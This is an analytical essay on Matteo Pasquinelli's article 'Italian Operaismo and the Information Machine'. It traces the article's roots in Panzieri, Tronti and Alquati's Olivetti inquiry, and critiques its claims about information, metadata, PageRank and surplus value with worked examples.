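# Matteo Pasquinelli's "Italian Operaismo and the Information Machine"

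## The article and the Italian Marxism behind it

*Italian Operaismo and the Information Machine* (2014) is an article by Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher now at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, about what workers give to their machines. Its main claim is that industrial workers were already information workers. Pasquinelli builds on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's observation that an industrial machine draws its energy from nature and its information from the worker. Steam took over the physical work, but someone still had to look, measure, judge and correct. In Pasquinelli's view, computers continue what the factory began. They collect the information people produce and extract metadata from it, which is information about information (who linked to what, and when).

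"Operaismo" is Italian for "workerism", a Marxist current of the 1960s whose members explained capitalist development by starting from workers' struggles. Pasquinelli takes his central concept, valorizing information, from one of them, Romano Alquati, who developed it after an inquiry among workers at the office-machine maker Olivetti. Alquati was writing during a debate about machinery that Raniero Panzieri and Mario Tronti had started. Pasquinelli's claim depends on that debate, because what workers knew would hardly matter if machines were simply applied science.

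The article went through several versions. Pasquinelli announced the first, an English essay, on the mailing list nettime on 14 October 2011, in a post titled *on 'machinic capitalism' and network surplus value* (2011). The essay's subtitle referred to a "political economy of the Turing machine", Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules. An Italian version appeared on the website Uninomade a month later, and the Brazilian journal Lugar Comum published a Portuguese translation, *Capitalismo maquínico e mais-valia de rede* (2011). The magazine Springerin published a German version, *Der Aufstieg der Metadatengesellschaft* (2013), or "The rise of the metadata society". The journal Theory, Culture & Society published what Pasquinelli calls the "extended and final version" online in February 2014 and in print in May 2015, which is why many citations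 read Pasquinelli (2015). The emphasis changed between the first version and the last. In 2011 Pasquinelli presented the Turing machine as the best available model of present-day capitalism. By 2014 operaismo was in the title, and the abstract opened with an informational turn already under way in the industrial revolution.

### Surplus value and the working day

In Marx's Capital, workers sell an employer their capacity to work, or labour-power, for a certain time. Money spent on wages is variable capital, because the work it buys can add more value than the wages cost. The difference is surplus value. Money spent on machines and materials is constant capital, which Marx held passes its own value on to the product and adds none. Marxists also call machines dead labour, meaning stored past work, as opposed to the living labour of people working now. In 2011 Pasquinelli kept to the orthodox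 view that only workers produce surplus value, because nobody can exploit a machine, and that a machine can at most increase it.

If workers on an eight-hour day take four hours to add as much value as their wages cost, those four hours are necessary labour and the other four are surplus labour. The rate of surplus value is surplus labour divided by necessary labour, which here is 100%. If food and clothing then get cheaper, so that two hours' worth of value buys what four hours' worth used to buy, and wages fall accordingly, surplus labour rises to six hours and the rate to six divided by two, or 300%. The working day is the same length, and the workers can still buy the same things. Marx calls this kind of gain relative surplus value. To reach 300% by lengthening the day alone, with necessary labour still at four hours, an employer would need twelve hours of surplus labour and a sixteen-hour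 day.

Employers adopt machinery because it makes goods cheaper. A baker buys a machine to produce a loaf for less than rivals can and keep the difference. The rivals then copy the machine, bread gets cheaper, and the necessary part of everyone's working day shrinks. This lowers the wage bill of every employer in the country, though no baker set out to do so. Marx's explanation therefore already includes competition, which matters for the objections below.

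As firms mechanise, they spend more on equipment relative to wages. Organic composition of capital is the name for this ratio, which the International Communist Party's *The Elements of Marxist Economics* (1929) abbreviates as C/V, constant over variable capital. A firm that spends 100 on machines and materials and 100 on wages has a ratio of 1; if it re-equips and spends 300 and 100, the ratio is 3. (Strictly, Marx reserves the term for changes in the ratio that reflect a change in technique. A pay rise alone would alter C/V without altering how anyone works.)

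### Panzieri against the "objectivists"

Operaismo took shape in a journal, Quaderni Rossi ("Red Notebooks"), which published six issues between 1961 and 1965. Its founder, Panzieri, had sat on the Central Committee of the Italian Socialist Party and translated the second volume of Capital. After falling out with the party's leaders, he settled in Turin, home of the carmaker FIAT. The first issue sold out within weeks, according to Steve Wright's history of the current, *Storming Heaven* (2002). It appeared at a good time. The CGIL, the left's main union federation, had suffered an unexpected defeat at FIAT in 1955, and its secretary admitted that the union had not properly examined how production was changing. Strikes followed in 1959 and 1960, and were fiercest in the most technically advanced firms, though not at FIAT. The union's Turin branch was ready to try something new and helped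 the journal's young intellectuals get into the factories.

That first issue carried Panzieri's *The Capitalist Use of Machinery* (1961), in which he attacks "objectivists" on his own side rather than management theorists. He focuses on a debate within the unions, above all a 1957 book by Silvio Leonardi on technical progress and labour relations. Leonardi and others had noticed real changes in the factories, but they thought the splitting of work into tiny tasks was temporary and that technology would later recombine the tasks into more skilled and responsible jobs. They even saw a rational side to Methods-Time Measurement, a system that assigns a standard time to each basic bodily movement, because a technician who studies times must also study methods. In their view, the technical process was sound, and the labour movement only had to correct the distortions that capitalist owners introduced.

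Panzieri replies with Marx's history of the factory. Workers sell their labour-power individually and begin to cooperate only in the workplace, under the employer's direction. The extra output from their cooperation therefore costs the employer nothing and looks like a power of capital itself. In the early workshops, which Marx calls manufacture, production still depended on craft skill, and owners constantly struggled with insubordinate craftsmen. Machinery let owners organise production without depending on those skills. A worker who would once have spent a lifetime handling one tool now spent it serving one machine. Panzieri concludes that "capital has determined technological development" from within, so there was never a neutral course of technical progress for capitalists to distort.

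Panzieri says the same of planning, which was awkward for a left that contrasted the anarchy of the market with the rationality of the plan. Large firms plan all the time. The more a firm has invested in machinery, the more it needs its workers to follow the schedule, so managerial authority grows along with constant capital. Panzieri describes this planning as despotism, and he thought that big companies were extending it from the factory to the market and wider society.

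In a passage close to Pasquinelli's subject, Panzieri discusses "information techniques", which managers use to tell workers about the production process as a whole so that the job regains some of its appeal and protest dies down. He thinks it is impossible to determine the point at which such information stops stabilising the employer's power. Two years later, Alquati was interested instead in the information that passes from workers to management.

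Panzieri denies that machinery is neutral, but he also looks forward to a "socialist use of machines" and grants that the automatic factory could potentially put the producers in charge. These positions are hard to reconcile. If despotism is built into the assembly line, a workers' council that takes over the line inherits it; if it lies only in how owners use the line, the machine looks neutral after all. Panzieri gives a political answer, calling for workers' control as a step towards revolution and denying that technical development would simply continue through the revolution. But he doesn't describe a machine that workers would have designed differently, and he never compares two designs. Nearly all his evidence about machinery consists of passages from Capital.

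An economist could answer that cost explains everything Panzieri describes. Firms buy machines that lower the cost of each unit, and those that refuse lose their customers. A cooperative facing the same prices would probably choose much the same equipment. The workerist reply is that cost itself depends on obedience, and a machine may be cheap because it gets a steady day's work out of people who would otherwise slow down or walk out. Pasquinelli gives a good historical example in his 2025 lecture *Vectors for Workers*, drawing on the Marxist writers Andreas Malm and Søren Mau. In Mau's account, steam replaced water power in nineteenth-century British industry, though it was neither cheaper nor more productive, because it let mill owners move close to towns and impose clock discipline there.

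If Malm and Mau are right, it is harder to explain steam's victory over water power by cost alone. But their case gives Panzieri only limited support. Mau attributes the defeat of water power to competition among firms as well as conflict with workers. Pasquinelli himself places Malm among the theorists who hold that owners *select* a technology that already exists. Mill owners may have chosen steam to discipline workers even if that aim did not shape the engine's design.

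### Tronti's reversal

Tronti, a Communist from Rome ten years younger than Panzieri, made a bolder claim. In the second issue of Quaderni Rossi he went back to nineteenth-century Britain, where workers' struggles and state intervention had shortened the working day. After this victory for the workers, employers could no longer add hours, so they turned to machinery to get more surplus out of the hours that remained. In the earlier example, cutting the eight-hour day to seven while wages still take up four hours reduces surplus labour to three hours, a rate of 75%. To regain the fourth hour of surplus labour, employers must bring necessary labour down to three hours, which requires higher productivity unless they reduce what workers can buy.

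By January 1964 Tronti had turned the sequence into a principle. His *Lenin in England* (1964) was the opening editorial of a new journal, Classe Operaia ("Working Class"). "We too saw capitalist development first and the workers second", he wrote, which he called a mistake. He argued that where capital is "socially developed", meaning roughly that the logic of the factory has spread to the whole of society, development follows working-class struggles and has to respond to them. Wright calls this reversal the "most scandalous novelty" of workerism. Panzieri had criticised the essay in mid-1963, before it appeared in print. By then the editors of Quaderni Rossi were divided over a big strike at FIAT in 1962. Adelino Zanini's *On the 'Philosophical Foundations' of Italian Workerism* (2010) explains that Tronti's side saw the strike as the start of an entirely new revolutionary path. Panzieri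 died in October 1964, at forty-three.

The trouble with the reversal is that employers also mechanise for reasons unrelated to strikes. They want to undersell a rival, burn less coal or fit more output into the same building, and they would want these things even if their workers never resisted. Workerists can reply that class struggle helps set the price of labour. When a manager calculates that a machine costs less than five workers, the cost of those workers reflects earlier fights over pay and hours, and perhaps a strike the manager expects next year. Competition spreads the machine from firm to firm, but it doesn't explain why labour was expensive. Workerists can also cite Marx, who thought one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 as weapons against working-class revolt.

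This is a good reply to anyone who treats wages as a given, but it doesn't show that struggle comes first. The coal bill isn't a record of strikes in the way the wage bill may be, and if every rise in labour costs counts as a trace of struggle, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. A better test would compare firms with similar wages and similar rivals but different histories of unrest. Tronti offers no such comparison, and Wright remarks that Tronti reached his discoveries by logical deduction. Tronti also didn't think that workers would win just because their struggle came first. In a line reprinted on the website Autonomies, he warned that without an organised revolution, capitalist development "will use those struggles for its own ends".

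Pasquinelli now holds a milder view than Tronti's. He writes that automation arrives where workers resist more and labour costs are high, but that other factors also play a role, including profit, time, space, energy and resources. He also describes a recent version of the dispute, in which Robert Brenner and Aaron Benanav blame underemployment on falling profits and investment rather than on automation, and Matthew Cole replies that they have replaced technological determinism with economic determinism while neglecting class struggle. They are arguing about what happens to jobs rather than why firms build the machines they do, but the disagreement over which cause comes first is the same.

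### Panzieri's place in Pasquinelli's work

Panzieri is missing from the early versions of the argument. The 2011 essay cites Alquati's Olivetti study and Tronti's 1966 book *Operai e capitale* ("Workers and Capital"), which reprints the editorial, but nothing by Panzieri. The abstract of the 2014 article names Alquati and five later thinkers of the current, but not Panzieri. In *AI at Work* (2024), by Pasquinelli, Alaimo and Gandini, Pasquinelli's contribution cites Panzieri's 1961 essay and Tronti's book for the idea that labour struggles are a primary force in technological change. In the 2025 lecture, he credits Panzieri with the critique of the idea that technology is neutral, and Tronti with the reversal. This later attribution is more accurate, since Panzieri had objected to the essay in which Tronti set out the reversal.

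Panzieri's idea reached Pasquinelli through Alquati. The 2011 essay credits Alquati with the view that a machine always embodies the power relations between classes, which Alquati had formed partly through Panzieri's reading of *Capital*.

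## What Alquati found at Olivetti: information as part of labour

Alquati applied this view of machinery to a factory in the summer of 1961, when he began talking to workers at Olivetti in Ivrea, a town north of Turin. The Turin federation of the Italian Socialist Party wanted preparatory work for a conference on the company, and offered a modest payment and the help of its activists in the plant. Fourteen years later, introducing a reprint of the resulting essay, Alquati was still annoyed that a contributor to Quaderni Rossi had passed the project off as sociology done by the journal's own sociologists. The journal's militants had been busy with strikes at Lancia and FIAT, and activists inside Olivetti did much of the work. Some of the Communists contributed more than some of the Socialists, whose party had asked for it.

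### Co-research

Alquati's method was co-research (*conricerca*), in which workers and militants investigate the workers' own workplace together in order to organise. Alquati began in politics under Danilo Montaldi, a pioneer of this kind of inquiry in Italy, whose guidance led him to Milan and then Turin, according to Viewpoint Magazine's *Coresearch and Counter-Research* (2013). In *Why Read Alquati Today?*, Wright describes co-research as a process in which people who would once have been interviewer and interviewee learn from each other. Alquati had already argued for co-research in a report on FIAT workers in the first issue of Quaderni Rossi. Pasquinelli's *The Labour of Information* says that Alquati first applied the method to work organised through cybernetics, or control by feedback, at Olivetti.

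Workers at Ivrea had reason to be wary of researchers. Many prominent Italian sociologists had started out at Olivetti, and workers said that this research had gone ahead "by experimenting on us", through new work rhythms. They would not help with a project that only led to another book or article, but they promised full support if it helped them organise.

The inquiry began with ordinary interviews, which gave the researchers enough facts to challenge the company's flattering account of itself. Alquati thought isolated workers repeated that account to make their situation bearable. In later talks, the researchers passed on what other workers had said and the solutions they had suggested. Some young workers who were new to politics then did small investigations of their own. Two people started the project, about ten activists joined them, and over the summer they held discussions with about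 a hundred workers, including foundry workers, assemblers, maintenance workers, designers, clerks and fork-lift drivers.

Alquati said that he was not seeking "any glimmer of statistical representativeness". Discussions with a hundred people whom activists had approached can't establish how common an opinion was at Olivetti, especially since the activists may well have started with those who were sympathetic. But the discussions are decent evidence of how a job works, for example when several assemblers explain how the conveyor sets their pace. Alquati also extends his analysis from Ivrea to colonial profits and the structure of world capitalism, where the discussions can supply only hypotheses, as he calls them.

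He later had doubts about the "co-" in co-research too, since the next stage was supposed to be inquiries that workers directed themselves. Viewpoint Magazine's introduction to his writings adds that he put quotation marks around anything he had picked up from workers, including slogans and phrases from pamphlets. It is therefore often hard to tell whether a quoted phrase is an observation or a catchphrase.

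### Typewriters, calculators and a "computer factory"

Alquati wrote the essay in the winter of 1961. Its five parts covered the inquiry itself, the organisation of work, the workers' struggle, the workers' outlook, and union and party organisation in the factory. Quaderni Rossi published only the first two, in instalments in 1962 and 1963. Alquati considered the other three the most important, but they remained unpublished after the journal split. The editors also cut the second part heavily, removing one section on incentives and pay differentials and another on piecework. As he told it, readers who saw only the account of how management organised the factory accused him of believing that the capitalist plan was all-powerful.

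The passages on information that Pasquinelli quotes all come from the 1963 instalment. The same part of the essay discusses technicians, whose freedom to move around the plant helped them spread forms of struggle, and schemes that gave workers a token say in decisions. It also describes the *ruffiani*, or toadies, whose high output set the piecework norm for everyone else. These topics all concern how a large plant runs, whatever it makes. The first instalment describes the assembly departments, which made the Lexicon 82 typewriter and the MC 22 and MC 24 calculators.

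Yet the conclusion of the 2014 article refers to "Alquati's computer factory". Pasquinelli repeats the phrase when praising Alquati's work in *The Automaton of the Anthropocene* (2017), and adds in the 2025 lecture that the factory was one of the first of its kind in the world. Olivetti did make computers, and launched a transistor-based mainframe, the Elea 9003, in 1959. But Fondazione Adriano Olivetti's *Normalizzare l'innovazione* (2021) places the company's electronics research in laboratories at Pisa and Borgolombardo, whereas the inquiry covered production at Ivrea, San Bernardo and Agliè. Electronics was also a separate division, which went to General Electric after a group of Italian companies took over Olivetti in 1964, according to Jim Carter, a scholar of Romance languages.

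The mistake makes the argument look weaker than it is. Typewriter assemblers are a harder case, and so a better one, for the claim that industrial workers were already information workers, because we would expect people who build computers to deal in information. But the correction also creates a problem for Pasquinelli, because "cybernetics" in Alquati's essay then most likely refers to the way managers planned and supervised production. In *Gli algoritmi del capitale*, the Italian anthology that reprints the 2011 essay, Pasquinelli suggests that today we would probably call this apparatus a digital network, but Alquati mostly describes conveyor belts on the shop floor.

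### Two flows through one job

Workers told Alquati that a man on the line "has only his hands" and that everything else was "the equipment", mainly the conveyors that brought parts from other workshops and carried them between stations. The conveyors ran at a regular pace under central control, and the company raised that pace month by month. Alquati concluded that the equipment now organised the work, while supervisors dealt with its errors.

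According to Viewpoint Magazine's account of Alquati, even when the company has fixed the order, pace and motions of the work, rationalised production runs normally only because workers break the rules and add decisions of their own. A planner can specify that a lever goes on at a certain station, but can't say in advance what to do about every lever that arrives slightly bent. Workers have long exploited this dependence on their judgement in the work-to-rule, a protest in which they reduce output by following their instructions exactly.

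Alquati's 1963 definition of information covers judgements of this sort. It defines valorizing information as what a worker passes to the means of production "on the basis of evaluations, measurements, and elaborations", to change the object's form and give it the required use value. Pasquinelli translates Alquati as saying that information is "essential to labour-force", which is weaker than the Italian *l'essenziale della forza-lavoro*. The Italian means that information is the essential thing in labour-power, not merely something labour-power needs.

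Control information goes to management. Alquati pictures the factory bureaucracy as a set of probes stuck into production, drawing out the information the employer needs to check that work is going as planned. He calls it "vertical" because it stands above production and produces nothing itself.

Suppose a woman on the Lexicon line fits typebars, the thin arms that carry the letters. She feels one arm stick, bends it a little, tries the key again and lets the typewriter move on. The next arm is cracked, so she throws it into the reject bin and takes another. Both judgements are valorizing information, because the typewriter wouldn't type properly without them. At the end of the shift a clerk counts the finished machines and the rejects. From this control information, the planning office learns how fast she works and that the press shop is sending out bad parts. The cracked arm has contributed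 to both flows, so the two terms describe what happens to information rather than two kinds of signal. The office has no record of the arm she bent back into shape.

The toadies show how control information could affect pay. When one worker beats the norm, management learns that the job takes less time than it thought and can tighten the piece rate for everyone. A colleague who keeps quiet about a short cut is holding back the same information. Alquati probably dealt with this most closely in the section on piecework that the editors cut. That is a pity, because his case needs detail on the link between information and wages.

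### From the office to the machine

Cybernetics is the study of control through feedback, in which a system measures its own output, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. Clerks and foremen in a factory office already did this when they counted the typewriters, compared the count with the plan and told someone to work faster. This is how Alquati connects bureaucracy to machinery. In the first instalment, he remarks that bureaucracy can be seen as either a growing apparatus of control or the progressive mechanisation of one. The conveyor had already taken over part of the supervisor's job, and other devices could take over the office work of counting and comparing.

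Numbers link the shop floor to the office. Alquati writes that cybernetics puts back together the functions of a workforce whose activity has broken up into tiny individual decisions. The key phrase, in Pasquinelli's translation, is "The 'bit' links up the atomized worker to the figures of the Plan". A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the woman's verdict on each typebar can be recorded as a one or a zero. The digits add up to a reject rate, which goes into next month's orders. This is the plan that Panzieri called despotic, and it now uses figures from the people it governs.

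But the bit records only her verdict, not how a sticking arm feels or how far to bend it. Pasquinelli writes that feedback machines capture workers' experience and knowledge of the production process, but a column of ones and zeros holds much less than that. Someone still has to work out what the workers knew and build it into something.

In the 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli reports that Alquati also separated information stored in bureaucratic apparatuses and archives from information built into methods, techniques and machines. The lecture cites page 130 of the 1975 collection, which is part of the reprinted Olivetti essay, so the distinction probably dates from the early 1960s as well. The reject counts belong in an archive, where they have no effect until somebody reads them. If an engineer studies the rejects, talks to the assemblers and designs a clamp that holds each arm at the right angle,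 part of the woman's judgement is built into the clamp, and her replacement won't need that part. Pasquinelli describes this as living information turning into dead information, on the model of Marx's living and dead labour.

The clamp example gives a fair reason for Alquati to use the word "information" rather than "skill". A worker takes her skill home in the evening, but information can pass into a file or a tool and stay in the factory. The example is invented, though. In the passages that Pasquinelli quotes, Alquati defines his terms and asserts how they fit together, but he names no worker whose judgement management recorded and no machine that engineers redesigned as a result. The inquiry gives good grounds for the account of the conveyor, but the theory of information looks more like Alquati's own interpretation, drawn from Marx and cybernetics, than something the hundred workers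 told him.

### Quantity or quality?

Alquati then defines productive labour by the information that workers process and transmit. The Portuguese version of the 2011 essay refers here to the "quantidade" (quantity) of information, but the Italian text in Pasquinelli's anthology quotes Alquati as writing *nella qualità delle informazioni*, "in the quality of the information". The English article of 2014, which Pasquinelli reprinted in 2017, also has "quality". "Quantity" is therefore a mistake, most likely by the translators. The Portuguese version also wrongly gives page 66 for a nearby passage from the 1963 instalment, which began on page 119.

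The wrong word would imply a much bigger theory. Marx measures value by labour time, meaning the hours a society normally needs to make something. If a quantity of information defined productive labour, one might measure value in bits instead of hours, and computers can count bits easily. Pasquinelli sometimes leans towards this theory even when he has the right word. He writes in the Italian essay that digital code turns information into value, and in 2017 he credits Alquati with probably the first "information theory of labor".

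By 1963 there was a standard way to measure information, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon had published in 1948. It measures how much uncertainty a message removes. If a part is faulty with probability p, a verdict on it carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

This comes to 1 when both verdicts are equally likely and approaches 0 as one of them becomes nearly certain.

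Olivetti also used parts from small outside workshops, and these parts had to pass an acceptance test before they reached the line. Alquati describes one workshop where a former worker employed sixty young women. An Olivetti inspector might check 600 of their parts in an eight-hour day. (The figures are an illustration, and assume that faults occur independently and that the office knows the usual fault rate.) If half the parts are faulty, the inspector's verdicts carry 600 bits. If a tenth are faulty, each verdict carries about 0.469 bits, for a total of about 281. If one in a hundred is faulty, the total is about 48. The inspector works the same hours with the same care in each case, but the inspection yields less information as the women make fewer faulty parts. With a gauge that halved the time per part, the inspector could produce the same 600 verdicts, and the same number of bits, in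 four hours.

So Shannon's bits don't track labour time. A defender might also count the measurements behind each verdict. This would raise the totals, but each reading would still count according to how surprising it was, not how long it took. Counting decisions instead of bits gives 600 on every version of the day, but it treats a two-second glance and a ten-minute examination as equal. Weighting the decisions by the time they take would fix that, but it would make labour time the measure again.

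A weaker claim is still defensible, and it is closer to what Alquati wrote. By his definition, information gives the product its required *use value*, or usefulness. For Marx a thing must be useful to have any value, but its usefulness doesn't determine how much value it has. A typewriter with sticking keys is hard to sell, so Olivetti needed the assemblers' judgement to turn their hours into surplus value. It also needed electricity, but it paid for each unit of that. The judgement came with labour-power that the company had already paid for by the hour or the piece, and the company could keep some of it in files and tools after the worker had left. "Quality" is the right word for this because it matters whether the woman bent the typebar back correctly, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

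## From the industrial machine to the society of metadata

Alquati wrote about information that workers supplied inside one company. Pasquinelli applies the idea to search engines and social networks, where most of the people supplying information aren't on anyone's payroll. His argument has six steps:

1. An industrial machine takes its energy from nature and its information from workers.
2. Under capitalism, a machine is a means of increasing surplus value.
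3. Workers' information gives products their use value, and firms store some of it in files and machines.
4. Productive knowledge of this kind now exists throughout society as well as in the factory.
5. An algorithm that a firm applies to this knowledge is a machine in Marx's sense.
6. Computers separate metadata from information, and whoever collects the metadata can measure social relations, improve machines and predict what people will do.

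Pasquinelli concludes that a "society of metadata" has emerged, in which value and control depend on extracting metadata. He doesn't number the six steps himself, but he argues for all of them in his 2011 essay, and he restates and revises the last in the conclusion of his 2014 article.

### Energy from nature, information from people

The argument begins with Simondon's *Technical Mentality*, which contrasts craft with industry. A glass-blower's lungs expand the bubble and the rhythm of blowing shapes it, so energy and information come from the same body. Simondon counts the work as industrial once a compressor supplies the air. He calls a machine a relay because energy and information enter it at separate points, which lets a weak input direct a powerful one.

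Pasquinelli equates the source of information with the worker, but in Simondon's account information enters when someone invents the machine, when someone builds and adjusts it, when an operator learns to use it, and when the operator runs it. Different people usually do these things, so a press operator supplies only some of the information that shapes a part. Pasquinelli can answer that inventors and fitters are workers too, since Marx's "collective worker" covers everyone whose labour goes into the product. Workers would then still be the source of information, but a salaried engineer's information would count in the same way as an assembler's.

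The 2011 essay also dates the information machine too early. Pasquinelli suggests that it preceded the steam engine. The Jacquard loom, which took its pattern from punched cards, can't show that, because it dates from 1801 and steam engines had been pumping water out of British mines since 1712. The loom does show that, long before electronics, a machine could take in information from a card with nobody making decisions at the controls.

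### Knowledge outside the factory

Pasquinelli moves beyond the factory by drawing on a debate about a few pages of the Grundrisse, Marx's notebooks of 1857–58. Marx writes there that general social knowledge, or the "general intellect", has become a direct force of production. Renato Solmi titled these pages the "Fragment on Machines" when he translated them for Quaderni Rossi in 1964. *Marx against Marx* calls the title regrettable because Marx describes an automatic system of machinery replacing separate tools. Marx locates most of this knowledge in fixed capital, the equipment that lasts through many rounds of production. In the 1990s, several Italian writers looked for this knowledge in people instead.

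Paolo Virno claimed in 1992 that after the age of mass production, workers have cognitive skills that nobody can build into a machine, which he called "mass intellectuality". Pasquinelli takes the idea of immaterial labour, meaning work that produces knowledge, communication or social ties, from Maurizio Lazzarato and Antonio Negri (1991). He divides it into cognitive labour, which creates new machines, and informational labour, which operates them and supplies valorizing information. Christian Marazzi argues that in services such as education and health care, the worker's own body takes over the function of fixed capital, because it stores past training as a machine stores past work. Carlo Vercellone divides capitalism into manufacture, industry and cognitive capitalism, and holds that capital subordinates labour differently in each, which leads to different conflicts.

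Virno's claim that nobody can build these skills into a machine is hard to reconcile with Pasquinelli's claim that metadata turn collective knowledge into machine intelligence. Pasquinelli could say that a search engine captures only traces of the skills. Someone who links to a good article on tax law leaves a record of a judgement, and the engine can use that record without being able to judge articles. Virno's claim also looks weaker than it did in 1992. In the 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli says that believers in the "knowledge society" underestimated how prone knowledge was to automation.

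Marazzi's claim raises a problem for Marx's ratio of constant to variable capital, which has no clear meaning if the same person counts as both. Pasquinelli sees this danger, and warned in 2011 that careless use of Deleuze and Guattari's term "machinic" would treat everything as productive and leave no way to tell living labour from dead labour.

### From information to metadata

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out. Pasquinelli treats it as a machine partly because, as the media theorist Alexander Galloway put it, code is the only language that is executable. Some algorithms turn one stream of information into another, as when a phone encodes a voice, but Pasquinelli is more interested in those that accumulate information and extract metadata. Whether an algorithm is a machine in Marx's sense depends on who uses it and for what. A sorting program on a home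 computer, like a sewing machine used at home, doesn't increase anyone's surplus value.

Pasquinelli thinks that the computer adds a split between information and metadata to the one Simondon described. In an email, for instance, the message is information, while the sender, recipient and time are metadata.

*metadata = data*, a short essay that takes up an argument from Galloway's book *Protocol*, rejects any formal distinction between data and metadata. The tags that format the text of a web page are metadata about the text. The page and its tags are then sent inside another wrapper with its own metadata, and so on down to the physical network, so each layer's metadata is ordinary data for the next. An industrial machine takes physically different inputs, such as coal and a hand on a lever, but a computer has only bits. The same web link is part of the text for a reader and metadata about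 another page for a search engine.

Pasquinelli's distinction makes more sense as one between people. The author of a page knows where its links go, but only a company that has copied much of the web knows who links to whom. Pasquinelli (2018) makes this clearer in *Metadata Society* than in the article. There he dates the society of metadata from Google's first data centre in 1998 and quotes the media theorist Lev Manovich, who divides people into those who create data, those who can collect it and those who can analyse it.

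### Improving machines and predicting crowds

In the conclusion of the 2014 article, Pasquinelli lists three uses of metadata: measuring the value of social relations, improving machines, and monitoring and forecasting mass behaviour. The second is the easiest to defend, because it doesn't depend on anyone measuring value. If people often misspell a search and then retype it correctly, the search engine can learn to offer the correction to the next person. Users' knowledge of spelling then becomes part of the company's software, much as an assembler's judgement might become part of a clamp. Pasquinelli calls the gain "code surplus value", a phrase from Deleuze and Guattari, and finds the same process in logistics and advertising.

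Pasquinelli's account of forecasting builds on Gilles Deleuze, who argued in 1990 that "societies of control" were replacing the disciplinary societies that confined people in schools, barracks and factories. In these new societies, control is continuous and treats each person as a "dividual", a set of entries in data banks. Pasquinelli adds that targeting individuals is no longer necessary, because collective trends are enough. His examples include governments tracking social media, city councils measuring traffic, and Google Flu, which used search terms to map the spread of flu.

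He also cites PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. This is a poor example, since under PRISM the National Security Agency collected the communications of chosen targets, including their content. Google Flu greatly overestimated flu in the American winter of 2012–13, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. The theorist Wendy Chun, whom Pasquinelli quotes in 2018, complains that Deleuze "accepts propaganda as technological reality" and erases the failures of control. Pasquinelli takes the criticism seriously. He says people can also use metadata against political control, and points to a tool for monitoring conflicts and human rights by the research group Forensic Architecture.

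### What PageRank measures

Pasquinelli bases his claim that metadata measure the value of social relations mainly on PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. In *Google's PageRank Algorithm*, Pasquinelli (2009) had already called for a political economy of PageRank and explained Google's power by the production of "attention value, cognitive value, network value". Academic citations work similarly, and in *The Number of the Collective Beast*, Pasquinelli (2014) discusses both PageRank and citations as networks that generate and measure value.

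Take a web of three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The algorithm splits each page's score equally among the pages it links to, so the scores have to satisfy

A = C

B = A/2

C = A/2 + B

and add up to 1. The solution is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. (Google's version also includes damping, which allows for a reader who sometimes jumps to a random page. With the usual setting, the scores come to about 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40.)

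A page's PageRank score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it, which is why *What is in PageRank?* (2012) calls the algorithm a recursive status index. Pasquinelli writes that information machines appear to measure value by the "number of links per node", but pages with the same number of incoming links can have different PageRank scores. For example, if pages A and B have one incoming link each, A can score twice as much as B because its link comes from page C, which has a high score and links to nothing else. In *Creating Networks Through Search*, Jones argues that PageRank identifies hubs in the network rather than pages of high quality.

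Suppose B's author spent a year on the page and A's author spent ten minutes. This doesn't affect their scores, because PageRank uses only links. If A's author deletes the link to B, B's score without damping falls to zero, though B took just as long to write. Marx would count only the time the job normally takes, but PageRank doesn't measure that either. The scores also always add up to 1, even if everyone on the web works twice as hard, so they can't show whether the total amount of surplus value has grown.

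PageRank measures status among pages, which isn't quite the same as attention either. The economist Herbert Simon proposed measuring attention by the minutes or hours a person spends on a message, as Celis notes in *The Machinic Temporality of Metadata* (2015). PageRank doesn't record how long anyone looked at a page, or whether anyone visited it. Google uses PageRank to direct attention, and earns money when advertisers pay to appear beside the results.

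Pasquinelli's comparison with the factory has a similar fault. He writes that heat engines measured value as energy per unit of time, but that is power. Marx measured value in hours of labour, so an hour at a light assembly bench can add as much value as an hour of shovelling coal.

### Who produces the surplus?

Deleuze and Guattari went further than Marx. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), they wrote that machines also work to produce value, and that scientific and technical knowledge generates a "machinic surplus value" in addition to human surplus value. In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), they claimed that a person can supply surplus value "without doing any work", and gave television viewers as an example.

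Marx's theory rules this out. Suppose a press embodies 1,000 hours of labour and stamps 100,000 parts before it wears out. It passes on 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, to each part. A press that embodied the same labour and stamped twice as many parts would pass on 18 seconds to each, and the total would still be 1,000 hours.

*Why Machines Don't Create Value* (Wright, 2021) defends the orthodox view that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit. In the 1980s, however, the economist John Roemer showed that the same accounting works with steel in place of labour. Whenever profits are positive, making a ton of steel uses up less than a ton of steel, directly and indirectly. Marxists therefore need a reason beyond the arithmetic to single out labour. The workerists had such a reason, since workers, unlike steel, can go on strike.

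Pasquinelli tries to reconcile Marx with Deleuze and Guattari. In 2011 he defines machinic surplus value as the process by which collective knowledge becomes constant capital, and a machine as a device that amplifies and accumulates a flow. He links this definition to an old root, *mach-*, which he connects with growth and power, but offers the etymology only as an exercise of the imagination. Machines so defined increase a surplus that still comes from living people. This is compatible with Marx, but Deleuze and Guattari had said that machines *produce* value, so Pasquinelli reconciles the two positions only by weakening their claim. *Code Surplus Value and the Augmented Intellect* describes their concept as an attack on the labour theory of value. It leaves the crisis of that theory unresolved, calling it a problem that has been open for so long that it has become "kitsch wallpaper".

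His idea of rent is more promising. A landlord can take a share of surplus value without producing any. In 2009 the Institute of Network Cultures reported a talk by Pasquinelli under the title *Are We Renting our Collective Intelligence to Google?*, and in the 2025 lecture he describes the AI business as a monopoly rent on collective knowledge and counts PageRank among its early forms. For search, this would mean that advertisers pay Google out of surplus that workers produced elsewhere. Google can charge them because it controls a ranking that everyone who writes links has helped to make. This explanation doesn't require machines to create value, but it makes "network surplus value" a misleading name for Google's income. *A Critique of the Political Economy of Algorithms* cites the article when it describes algorithms as tools for accumulating surplus value from metadata, a description that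 also fits rent.

Other critics, including Mark Andrejevic, treat internet users as unpaid workers. Users' time online does help companies earn money, but because users receive no wages, calculating their rate of surplus value would mean dividing by zero.

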